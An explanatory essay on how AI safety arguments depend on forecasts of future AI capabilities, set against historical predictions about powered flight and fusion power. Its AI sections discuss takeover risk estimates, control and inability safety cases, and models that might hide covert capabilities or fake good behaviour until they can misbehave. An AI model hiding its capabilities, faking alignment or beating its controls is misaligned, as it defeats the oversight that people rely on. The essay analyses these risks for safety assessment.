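# How much weight safety arguments should place on assumed future capabilities

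## What does it mean for a safety argument to assume a future capability?

Many arguments about AI safety contain a capability assumption, which is a premise about what AI will or will not be able to do, either by some date or ever. The assumption may be explicit, as when a researcher gives a probability that AI will outperform people at almost everything within a year, or it may be left unstated in a plan or a test result. Nobody can check it directly because it concerns the future, so people rely on trends, expert opinion and the long record of earlier forecasts. That record includes confident expert predictions about aircraft, fusion power, machine translation, self-driving cars and AI itself, many of which are now old enough to compare with what happened.

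### Danger, inability and delegation

A danger argument holds that a future capability would cause serious harm. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made such an argument when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as claiming "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as it can, but hoped it would be lower because governments might slow development. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published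 a week later, quotes him, speaking as a private citizen, as describing "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year.

An inability argument instead claims that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses one to argue that misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It starts from the claim that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they can do little unseen. The evaluation group METR examined the report's section on AI that automates research and development in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

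In a delegation argument, future AI does the work of making AI safe. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automating this research as a way for safety work to "keep pace" with AI that increasingly builds itself. Christiano's interview reaches a similar conclusion. In Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the remaining hope is that AI systems find the solution themselves.

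A wrong capability assumption has different consequences in each case. If superintelligence does not arrive by 2029, the harm does not come either, at least by that route. People lose whatever they spent or gave up on precautions, those who called for the precautions lose some credibility, and everyone can see that the date has passed. An inability argument fails when a system turns out to be more capable than its testers thought. This can happen without anyone noticing, and nothing else prevents the harm unless someone has built another safeguard. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own report that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

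Delegating safety work to future AI fails if that AI arrives too late or with the wrong skills. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents beat 28 experienced researchers at devising ways to reduce ten measurable faults. But Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. If AI speeds up the development of dangerous systems before it can do conceptual safety research, the research that people left to it will not be done when they need it.

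So doubting AI progress is not always cautious. A sceptic who thinks companies oversell their models has the same reason to discount Christiano's warning as to discount a plan in which AI solves alignment. Someone who expects rapid progress can take the plan more seriously, but should not rely for long on the limits of today's models.

Some arguments don't include a date. A conditional argument has the form "if AI can do X, then Y follows". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, offered one in Toronto when he compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Someone can accept that comparison and still think such a system is a century away, so mocking a forecast date doesn't refute the argument. But the conditional alone gives no reason to act this year rather than in thirty years.

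### Saying what the capability is

An operational description of a capability specifies the task, how reliably a model can do it, how much time and money it takes, and by when the model will be able to do it. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) summed up OpenAI's release of the model in September 2026 with the term "artificial general intelligence", which different people define differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* more usefully reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. These figures provide most of an operational description, but they leave out the price, and an average score is only a loose guide to whether the model will manage any particular task.

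Much of the debate about AI risk concerns "automating AI research", a capability that people define loosely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told US senators that AIs already write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. If automating AI research means writing the code, the capability had arrived by then. METR (2026) applied a stricter standard in June, when it judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". METR's 38 hardest software tasks were too few to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the judgement also drew on trends and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic's own policy uses a test of speed. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which the company's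 models had not reached in its August report.

Suppose someone argues that catastrophe will follow once AI can automate AI research, and a year passes without one. A critic can say the argument is wrong because AI was writing the code all along and nothing terrible happened. A defender can reply that AI could not yet run a research project for weeks without help, so the condition was never met. Both have evidence, but the argument is untestable because nobody specified beforehand what would count as automating AI research. Kokotajlo's own forecast is more testable. He gave about a 50% chance that AI will do the whole research process, not just the coding, by the end of 2028. That specifies a task, a date and a probability, but not how reliable the AI must be or how much it can cost.

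### Two factors

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, for how likely something is. A conditional probability is how likely it is on the supposition that something else is true: a wet pavement may be unusual on a random summer day and nearly certain given rain. Danger arguments need both, because the harm can come only if the capability does:

**P(harm through the capability) = P(capability arrives in the period) × P(harm | capability arrives)**

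Suppose a capability has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a 5% chance of causing serious harm if it does. The risk of serious harm over the five years is then 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%. A critic who thinks the chance of arrival is only 10% would put the risk at 0.5%, which is still high if the harm would be catastrophic.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. If the chance of harm given that the capability arrives is still 5%, the chance of arrival must be no higher than 2% to meet that threshold, since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. To dismiss the danger, the critic would therefore need to be justifiably at least 98% sure that the capability won't arrive, which is far more confidence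 than an expert expresses by saying "it probably won't happen."

The probability that a capability causes harm if it arrives depends on what people do before then. Every safety measure has a lead time, the time it takes to prepare, and won't be ready if the capability arrives sooner. We can use the same multiplication to estimate the chance that a plan to delegate safety work to AI succeeds. If there is a 50% chance that AI can do the work in time, and a 50% chance that it does the work properly if it can, the plan has a 25% chance of success.

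Both factors must rest on the same assumptions. Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, but his 10% for takeover allows for the possibility that developers do slow down. Dividing the 10% by that third gives about 30%, but this is not his probability that superintelligence would lead to takeover. For full speed ahead he said only "significantly more than" 10%, so his figures do not determine the second factor.

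One way to estimate the chance that a capability will arrive is to start with a base rate, which is how often claims or events of a given kind have turned out true, before considering the details of the case. The set of past cases used to calculate it is the reference class. Suppose engineers made 20 dated promises of a new machine and kept 4 of them. The base rate is 20%. Suppose also that six of the promises came from teams with a working prototype, and that those teams kept three. The base rate for teams with a prototype is then 50%. We can't calculate which class a promise about AI belongs to, and six cases are very few to base an estimate on. The estimate could also come from people with a good forecasting record, such as superforecasters, the term researchers use for people whose probability forecasts proved accurate in past tournaments.

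### Impossible, or soon

Two kinds of past claims are relevant to how likely an assumed capability is to arrive. An impossibility claim is that something can't be done, either ever or by any foreseeable means. An imminence claim is that it will be done soon, usually by a stated date. A person can reject both and think that the thing is possible but far off.

Impossibility claims and dated promises are also tested differently. A single success refutes the claim that something can never be done, but no number of failed attempts proves it, so an old impossibility claim that looks sound may still be false. A dated promise can be checked when the date arrives. If the promise fails, the length of the delay still matters. The slip factor measures this by dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait, so a machine promised in five years and delivered in fifteen has a slip factor of 3.

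To score a claim of either sort one needs five items. For Christiano's statement in Toronto they look like this:

1. **Who and when:** Paul Christiano, 9 November 2026.
2. **The exact claim:** a high risk of AI takeover within three years, at roughly even odds if development goes as fast as possible.
3. **Its stated ground:** an "extremely alarming" trajectory in the field over the previous three to six months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds, from the later interview, hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.
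4. **The date implied:** November 2029.
5. **The outcome:** open.

The exact wording matters because claims change as people pass them on. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, AI will probably kill most of us. But in the opening words that Wells transcribes, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover, which is a weaker claim and conditional on a takeover happening. Even a complete entry may not settle whether a forecast was good. If November 2029 comes without a takeover, that won't refute a forecast of even odds, especially if governments did slow development down. Only a large number of such forecasts, taken together, can show whether events that a forecaster gives a 50% chance happen about half the time.

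### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort safety case arguments into four categories and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Category | Why the AI causes no catastrophe | The robber | Assumption about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not in any realistic setting | is an infant | The AI is too weak, and stays too weak |
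| Control | It cannot get past the restrictions on it | is in jail | The AI is too weak to beat the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | It would not, even if it could | does not steal | None in principle |
| Deference | Credible AI advisors judge it safe | is no threat, according to the head of the security service | The advisors judge at least as well as human decision-makers |

Inability arguments depend most heavily on capability. To make one, a red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways a system could do terrible harm, designs safer stand-in tasks that the system would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm, and shows that it fails them even after extra training on how to do them. The argument also depends on a forecast that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or other people modify it. Developers can rely less on this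 forecast by showing a wide margin between what the system can do now and what would be dangerous. Control arguments have the same structure but also take into account the restrictions placed on the system.

Trustworthiness arguments come closest to making no assumption about capability, but one version assumes that the system isn't capable of faking good behaviour until it has a chance to misbehave. Deference arguments need AI that is both highly capable and honest. They are similar to delegation arguments, except that the AI is trusted to judge safety rather than to do the work. The table has no row for danger arguments because they are arguments against safety. Their nearest equivalent is the "risk case", which *Safety Cases* recommends that outside experts write and regulators read alongside the developer's case.

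Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the categories in the order of the table as AI improves. They rated inability strong as evidence but weak on scalability, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Safety arguments would therefore go from assuming that AI is too weak to do harm to assuming that it is capable enough to judge whether other AI is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses these categories, in a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment, but AI systems have changed faster than the categories have. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues wrote that current AI seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement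 Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of its new models Critical for cybersecurity.

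## What did experts say about powered flight before 1903, and where did their reasoning fail?

On 17 December 1903, the bicycle makers Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first sustained, controlled flights in a powered aeroplane, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Several eminent scientists and engineers had recently dismissed the idea, and people still quote them against anyone who doubts a new technology, including AI. Some of these quotations have no traceable source. The authentic ones are mostly more careful, and one rests on a detailed physical argument, so we can see which step was wrong.

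### What the sceptics wrote

The most famous line, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", has no known authentic source, according to Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*. The physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly said it in 1895. MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, presents it as genuine, and Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists it first. A short letter from Kelvin does survive, dated 8 December 1896. He wrote it to Baden Baden-Powell, a kite experimenter who, according to the University of Houston, was trying to rebuild the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined to join because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He didn't explain his doubt, predict when flight might be achieved, or say that it was impossible.

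Rear Admiral George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, was also more guarded than his reputation suggests. Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012) quotes his 1901 judgment, which concerned the commercial prospects of flight at the time, that "the hope of a commercial solution" was no nearer than it had been ages ago.

The New York Times published its editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on launch. The writer jokingly estimated that a working machine would take "from one million to ten million years", reasoning that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve flight, and a wingless one ten thousand, then passive matter might need a thousand times as long. Langley failed again on 8 December. Two days later the paper advised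 him to stop wasting his time, in an editorial quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). The Wrights flew a week after that editorial appeared.

Even Wilbur Wright was once pessimistic about how soon people would fly. According to Great Aviation Quotes, in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908 he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew two years later, a slip factor of 2/50, or 0.04. The English wording varies between collections, and Wilbur was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier. He had never thought flight impossible, though. In a letter of May 1900, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

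### Newcomb's scaling argument

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and mathematician with an international reputation, is supposed to have called flight "utterly impossible" in 1902, but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that this line has no source either. He explained his actual doubts at length in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) and in an article for *The Independent* of 22 October 1903. He later combined the article with parts of the 1901 piece for a chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

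In 1901 Simon Newcomb began by declining to answer yes or no, but concluded that carrying even one man at will would take "some new metal or some new force". In 1903 he still allowed that past failures did not prove the case. In the 1906 chapter he left out that caution and called it demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would make a practicable machine for flying long distances.

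His main argument went like this:

1. Take two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension.
2. The larger one has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the volume, and so 8 times the weight.
3. Its wings have only 2 × 2 = 4 times the area.
4. The air supports a machine in proportion to its wing area, so the larger machine gets half as much support per pound.
5. With enough enlargement, the machine can no longer lift itself, let alone a man.

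Suppose a toy machine weighs 10 grams and its wings can support 40 grams, which leaves 30 grams for a load. If we multiply every dimension by *s*, the machine weighs 10*s*³ grams and its wings can support 40*s*² grams, which leaves 40*s*² − 10*s*³ grams for a load.

| Size | Weight of machine (g) | Weight the wings support (g) | Possible load (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
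| 3 | 270 | 360 | 90 |
| 4 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

Newcomb gave the example of a flying machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry one button. He calculated that a machine twice the size would carry two or three buttons and never more than four. He cited nature as support, saying that no flying animal is larger than the condor, which weighs much less than a man.

The geometry is correct, and aircraft designers still have to account for it. But it shows only that a given design has a size limit, not what that limit is. The toy machine reaches its limit at four times its original size because its wings can support four times its weight. If they could support forty times its weight, the limit would be forty times its original size. Newcomb asked how many times an inventor could enlarge the machine before it fell, but he gave no number.

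### The hidden premise

Newcomb's argument also assumes that only size changes. Alexander Graham Bell objected that a builder could change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law covered only machines "on the same model throughout". He kept his conclusion even though the law, limited in this way, no longer ruled out a man-carrying aeroplane.

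Speed was one thing a builder could change. A wing's support grows with the square of its speed, so if the machine in the last row of the table flies twice as fast, its wings support 2,560 grams and it can carry 1,920. Newcomb knew that speed helps, and he wrote that a plane ten feet square would need to fly at no more than a few hundred feet a second to carry a man. But he couldn't see how anyone would land it. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) shows that he was already raising this difficulty in the 1903 article. He also thought that any engine failure would be fatal.

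An aeroplane without power glides, but both objections treat it as a dead weight. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had landed gliders many hundreds of times in the 1890s, though a crash killed him in 1896. An aeroplane also did not need to fly so fast. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* reports that the Wrights' best flight of 1903 covered just over half a mile through the air in 59 seconds. That is about 45 feet a second. Newcomb had reasoned from a small flat plane, but the Wrights used large curved wings. The engineer Octave Chanute reported in *Chanute Experiments* that Lilienthal's curved wings gave three to seven times the support of flat ones at small angles.

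Newcomb was wrong about materials for a similar reason. In 1901 he wished for a metal that could form a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Its density would have to be at most 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, only slightly less than aluminium's, so the difficult requirement was stiffness. Builders got the stiffness from the structure rather than the material. Chanute, who had designed railway bridges, braced a two-winged glider like a bridge in 1896, and the Wrights built theirs in much the same way from wood, cloth and wire.

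Newcomb considered steam and electricity as power sources but left out the petrol engine, which already drove motor cars. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his 1894 survey of flying machines, Chanute gave the weight of gas engines in 1890 as 88 pounds per horsepower and described how fast engine weights were falling. The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

Newcomb predicted in 1901 that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and carry nothing heavier than an insect. He could have found much of the evidence against this in print. In 1896, Bell had watched Langley's steam-driven model, which weighed more than 20 pounds, fly over half a mile. An old Scientific American article, *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, had also reported that heavier flying animals have less wing for their weight, as the scaling law predicts, but still fly.

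### The people who thought flight was close

Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, built a steam-powered machine of more than three tons that briefly lifted off its test track in 1894. He never followed this up, which Newcomb counted as evidence against flight. In France, Clément Ader made an uncontrolled hop of about 50 metres in 1890, then lost his military funding when a later machine failed its trials in 1897. Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, built a full-size machine that was largely an enlargement of his successful models. Its structure was weak, as Newcomb's law predicts when a design is scaled up unchanged. The Smithsonian later pointed out in Langley's defence that a French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in 1907 with essentially the same design.

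All three were wrong about their own machines, and an investor in any of the famous projects would have lost the money, but the optimists were right that powered flight was near. In October 1902 a reviewer wrote in The Spectator's *Human Flight* that "many think that we are on the verge of a solution", and the Wrights flew 14 months later.

Optimists did worse when they named a date. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, dated 1 January 1908, Wright recalled that three leading figures in French aviation had predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. France still hadn't, so the wait was already at least eight times as long as predicted. Wilbur stood by his own forecast that an independent solution would take at least five years. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre near Paris. This was far short of what the Wrights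 had done by 1905, but much closer to a solution than Wilbur had expected.

### What the Wrights knew

Newcomb described the pilot as "dead weight" that a bird doesn't have to carry, but the Wrights relied on the pilot to keep the machine balanced. The pilot could raise or lower the nose with a movable surface in front, tilt the machine sideways by twisting the wings, and turn the nose left or right with a rudder. The Wrights practised this in more than 700 glides in 1902, and each glide ended in a landing, which Newcomb thought nobody had worked out how to do.

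The Wright brothers also had better data. Their 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated from published tables, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the forces on scores of miniature wings. Wilbur made his fifty-year forecast that same year. Although he knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, his estimate was too long by a factor of 25.

The Wrights' engine mattered less than people often suppose. It was light enough to prove Newcomb wrong, but Langley's engine was far better, producing more than 50 horsepower from about 200 pounds, and his aircraft still crashed into the Potomac.

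Wilbur Wright publicly described the brothers' early gliding experiments to Chicago engineers in September 1901, in the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. But the wind-tunnel measurements stayed private, and Lienhard, a historian of engineering, found no sign of the brothers in a leading aeronautical journal of January 1903. They remained little known even after they succeeded. Chanute reported an apparent success by the Wrights in Popular Science Monthly (1904), and by October 1905 they could stay up for half an hour, yet American Heritage describes them as still unknown to press and public. They then stopped flying until 1908 while they tried to sell the machine. The first detailed drawings of it appeared in a newspaper on 29 May 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Newcomb's most confident statement came out in a book more than two years after the machine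 he ruled out had first flown.

In October 1903, an outside expert could see the best-funded American project fail but didn't know about the one that was about to succeed. Some pessimism about the next few years was therefore excusable, but not the claim that no possible combination of known materials could produce powered flight.

### The claims in the record

| Who and when | Claim | Stated ground | Date implied | Outcome |
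|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin, 1896 | No faith in flight except by balloon | None | None | Wrong in spirit, too vague to score |
| Newcomb, 1901 | Carrying one man needs a new metal or force | Scaling, weight of engines | None | Refuted in 1903 |
| Melville, 1901 | Commercial flight no nearer than ages ago | Long history of failure | None | Wrong about progress, right that commerce was distant |
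| Wilbur Wright, 1901 (told in 1908) | No human flight for 50 years | None | 1951 | Flew in 2 years |
| "Many", in The Spectator, 1902 | Flight is on the verge of solution | None | Soon | Right, in 14 months |
| New York Times, October 1903 | One to ten million years | Evolution of birds | Remote future | 69 days, but a joke |
| Newcomb, 1906 | No known means allow practicable long flights | Scaling, landing, engine failure | None | Refuted by 1911 at the latest |
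| Three leading figures in French aviation, about 1906 | France will surpass the Wrights in three months | None known | 1906 | Not done two years later |
| Wilbur Wright, restated in 1908 | At least five years to an independent solution | Rivals' failed forecasts | Five years or more | Doubtful after Farman's flight |

The latest date given here for Newcomb is that of Harry Atwood's flight in stages from St. Louis to New York. In response to the flight, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him. Of all these statements, only Newcomb's are clear claims of impossibility.

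The sceptics were more accurate about the limits of early aircraft. Newcomb expected that, even with a new discovery, a flying machine would carry no more than its owner, and the Wrights did not take up a passenger until May 1908. He also warned that propellers might fail, and in September 1908 a broken propeller caused a crash that killed Orville Wright's passenger, Thomas Selfridge. Melville's doubts about commercial flight also remained justified for some time. The first scheduled aeroplane service, which opened in Florida in 1914, carried one passenger at a time. Newcomb had advised anyone who wanted aerial navigation with existing knowledge to build very large airships, since a balloon's lift grows in proportion to its volume. German airships were carrying paying passengers by 1910.

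## Why has fusion power been forecast so often and arrived so late?

Wilbur Wright predicted that flight was fifty years away, two years before it was achieved. Forecasts of fusion power have mostly been too optimistic instead. Physicists, governments and companies have been predicting when it will arrive since 1955, and many of those dates have passed, but nobody has yet sold electricity from a fusion plant. The usual defence is that the forecasts assumed funding that never came, and we can test that defence using a detailed US plan from 1976.

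### What has to work

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Even this mixture has to reach about 100 million degrees, because nuclei repel each other and only fast ones collide hard enough to join. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma must also be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and must hold its heat long enough for fusion to release at least as much energy as the heating used.

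Density and confinement time can substitute for each other. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnets, uses plasma some 250,000 times thinner than air and has to keep it hot for seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a tiny fuel capsule to many times the density of lead, so it needs less than a billionth of a second of confinement. Physicists multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get a single measure called the triple product.

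"Success" in fusion power can mean several things. Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. Whole-plant gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it uses. A plant could do well on both and still fail commercially because its electricity costs too much or it keeps breaking down.

In the National Ignition Facility's successful shot of December 2022, the laser delivered about 2 megajoules to the target and fusion released about 3, according to EnergyNow (2023). Q, the ratio of energy released to energy delivered, was therefore about 1.5. But the laser used some 300 megajoules. If a generator had turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, it would have recovered 1.2 megajoules, or 0.4% of what the laser used.

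Tokamaks waste less, but they also need a Q well above 1. Suppose half the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma, and the plant turns 40% of all the heat into electricity. For each megawatt of heating that reaches the plasma, the plant uses 2 megawatts of electricity and produces 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. At Q = 1 it produces 0.8 megawatts, less than half of what it uses. It breaks even at Q = 4, not counting the electricity for its magnets and pumps.

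### Twenty years, said in 1955

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, made the best-known early forecast in August 1955, when he opened a United Nations conference in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" (IAEA, 2008). He argued that no known science ruled this out and noted that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported a stronger claim, that by 1975 people would have turned fusion into "useful electric power", and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative.

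His slip factor depends on which claim we score. JET, a European tokamak in England, first produced more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991, which gives 36/20 = 1.8. If a method has to release more energy than it puts into the fuel, the date is 2022 and the factor is 3.4. The version in TIME is still open after 71 years, so its slip factor is at least 3.6. (For an open forecast, the wait so far gives a minimum.)

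In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion, because it was giving off neutrons, which deuterium nuclei release when they fuse. John Cockcroft, the head of the laboratory, told the press that he was "90 per cent certain" that a controlled nuclear reaction had taken place. By May the scientists had withdrawn the claim. Most of the neutrons had come from a small number of nuclei accelerated by instabilities in the plasma. The plasma as a whole was too cool for fusion, so the neutrons were not evidence that a larger machine would produce power.

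Cockcroft was more careful that September, at the second Geneva conference. He agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that reaching break-even, where fusion energy equals the energy input, "may well take ten years", and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. NIF reached break-even after 64 years, a slip factor of 6.4, if we count only the laser light as input. But Cockcroft was referring to energy fed into plasmas in magnetic machines like ZETA. No magnetic machine has reached break-even, so the slip factor for his forecast is at least 6.8.

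Edward Teller, the American physicist known for the hydrogen bomb, allowed more time, expecting people to be able to exploit fusion before the end of the century. He compared the field to flight a hundred years earlier, when nobody understood turbulent air. Flight took another 45 years, and the same interval would have put fusion in 2003. The most accurate judgement of 1958 came in an internal memo by H. de Laboulaye, a deputy director general of the IAEA. He wrote that specialists already knew industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the current approaches worked at all.

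### The plan with five dates

By 1976 the tokamak had become the leading design. That year, the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five funding levels, called Logics, and gave each its own date for a demonstration reactor.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | None given |
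| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the faster plans had slightly lower total costs because they had fewer years of running costs. Only Logic V, the maximum effort, cost much more. Logic III needed no more money overall than Logic II, but needed it sooner. By the end of the 1990 budget year, Logic III required nearly $9 billion in 1978 dollars and Logic II required $5.8 billion. Prices roughly doubled between 1978 and 1990, so these come to about $18 billion and $11.5 billion in 1990 dollars. The United States had spent about $11 billion by then, including everything from before 1978. Its programme was therefore funded below the level of Logic II, for which the planners had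 promised nothing before the 21st century.

It would be unfair to count 1998 as a failed forecast, because ERDA gave that date on the condition that Congress funded Logic III, and Congress didn't. Since nobody can now check the claim, it would also be wrong to say that fusion would have arrived on time with enough money. The schedule also assumed good results in physics and engineering, and ERDA gave no probability for getting them.

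Princeton's Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor was one part of the plan that did get funded. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982, a slip factor of about 1.3. ERDA had also described it as the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium, but it didn't begin doing so until December 1993, 11 years after its first plasma. At its best, it produced about a quarter as much fusion power as the heating power it received.

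People also forgot that the forecast dates depended on funding. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a goal of a demonstration plant around 2000, then did not provide the larger budgets the law called for. By 1990 US planners were aiming for 2020, if annual funding rose to about $600 million by the mid-1990s. Congress instead cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996. Anyone who remembers only "by 2000" and "by 2020" will count two broken promises, but both forecasts depended on funding that Congress did not provide.

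But people who ask when fusion will arrive want a forecast that accounts for how much governments will actually spend. If a planner in 1976 thought there was a 20% chance that Congress would fund Logic III, and a 50% chance of keeping to the schedule if it did, the planner should have given the 1998 date a 10% chance. The funding defence leaves out the 20%. It also doesn't excuse Bhabha or Cockcroft, who didn't make their forecasts conditional on a budget.

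People still defend fusion's late arrival by pointing to funding. An expert in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* predicts that progress will come "in proportion to resources and funding". Projects that received billions are a better test of this claim than the 1976 plan.

### Two projects that got the money

The US government built NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. When the laboratory finished it in March 2009, it aimed to reach ignition, meaning more fusion energy than laser energy, by the end of September 2012. Computer simulations had suggested this was achievable. In the experiments, however, the capsules collapsed unevenly and the fuel mixed with the shell around it, so the deadline passed with yields far below the goal. Ignition came on 5 December 2022, 13.7 years after completion rather than the expected 3.5, a slip factor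 of 3.9. Measured from 2006, when the ignition campaign began, the factor is about 2.7. Forecasters usually look worse when we measure from a late, confident restatement than from the original promise.

ITER, a giant tokamak in southern France, is a joint project of the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea. It is meant to reach Q = 10 but not to generate electricity. Its schedule has changed several times:

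| Schedule set in | Planned start of operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

Each time the partners agreed on a schedule, the start was about ten years away. The 2006 forecast already has a slip factor of at least 2, and it will reach 2.8 if ITER starts in 2034. These figures slightly overstate the delay, because the 2024 plan has the project start with a more complete machine than the earlier plans, which began with a brief first test. Even so, ITER has moved its deuterium-tritium experiments from 2035 to 2039. Faulty and late components caused much of the delay. Nobody had built such a machine before, and seven partners were making its parts. Lack of money doesn't explain the delay well, since the partners paid far more than they had planned.

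### The companies at the end of 2026

Private investors have since supplied much of the money that researchers used to ask governments for. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of MIT in 2018, has raised $4 billion. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), the company puts this at about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised, which implies a total of about $13 billion.

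CFS is building SPARC, a compact tokamak with unusually strong magnets. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to be running in 2025. Workers were still finishing the assembly in August 2026, so the slip factor was at least 1.2. In a post on its blog, CFS said it expected to start operating SPARC "in coming months", make a first plasma and then work up gradually to Q > 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). Plasma physicists who reviewed the early design mainly doubted that the company could build the magnets. CFS demonstrated a large prototype magnet in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets. This is good evidence that SPARC will reach Q > 1, though a power plant needs a Q several times higher. CFS plans to have its first plant, ARC, on the grid in the early 2030s.

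Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, promised to be much faster. It squeezes plasma with magnetic pulses and aims to recover electricity directly as the plasma expands. In 2021 Helion said its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a power plant, Orion, by 2028.

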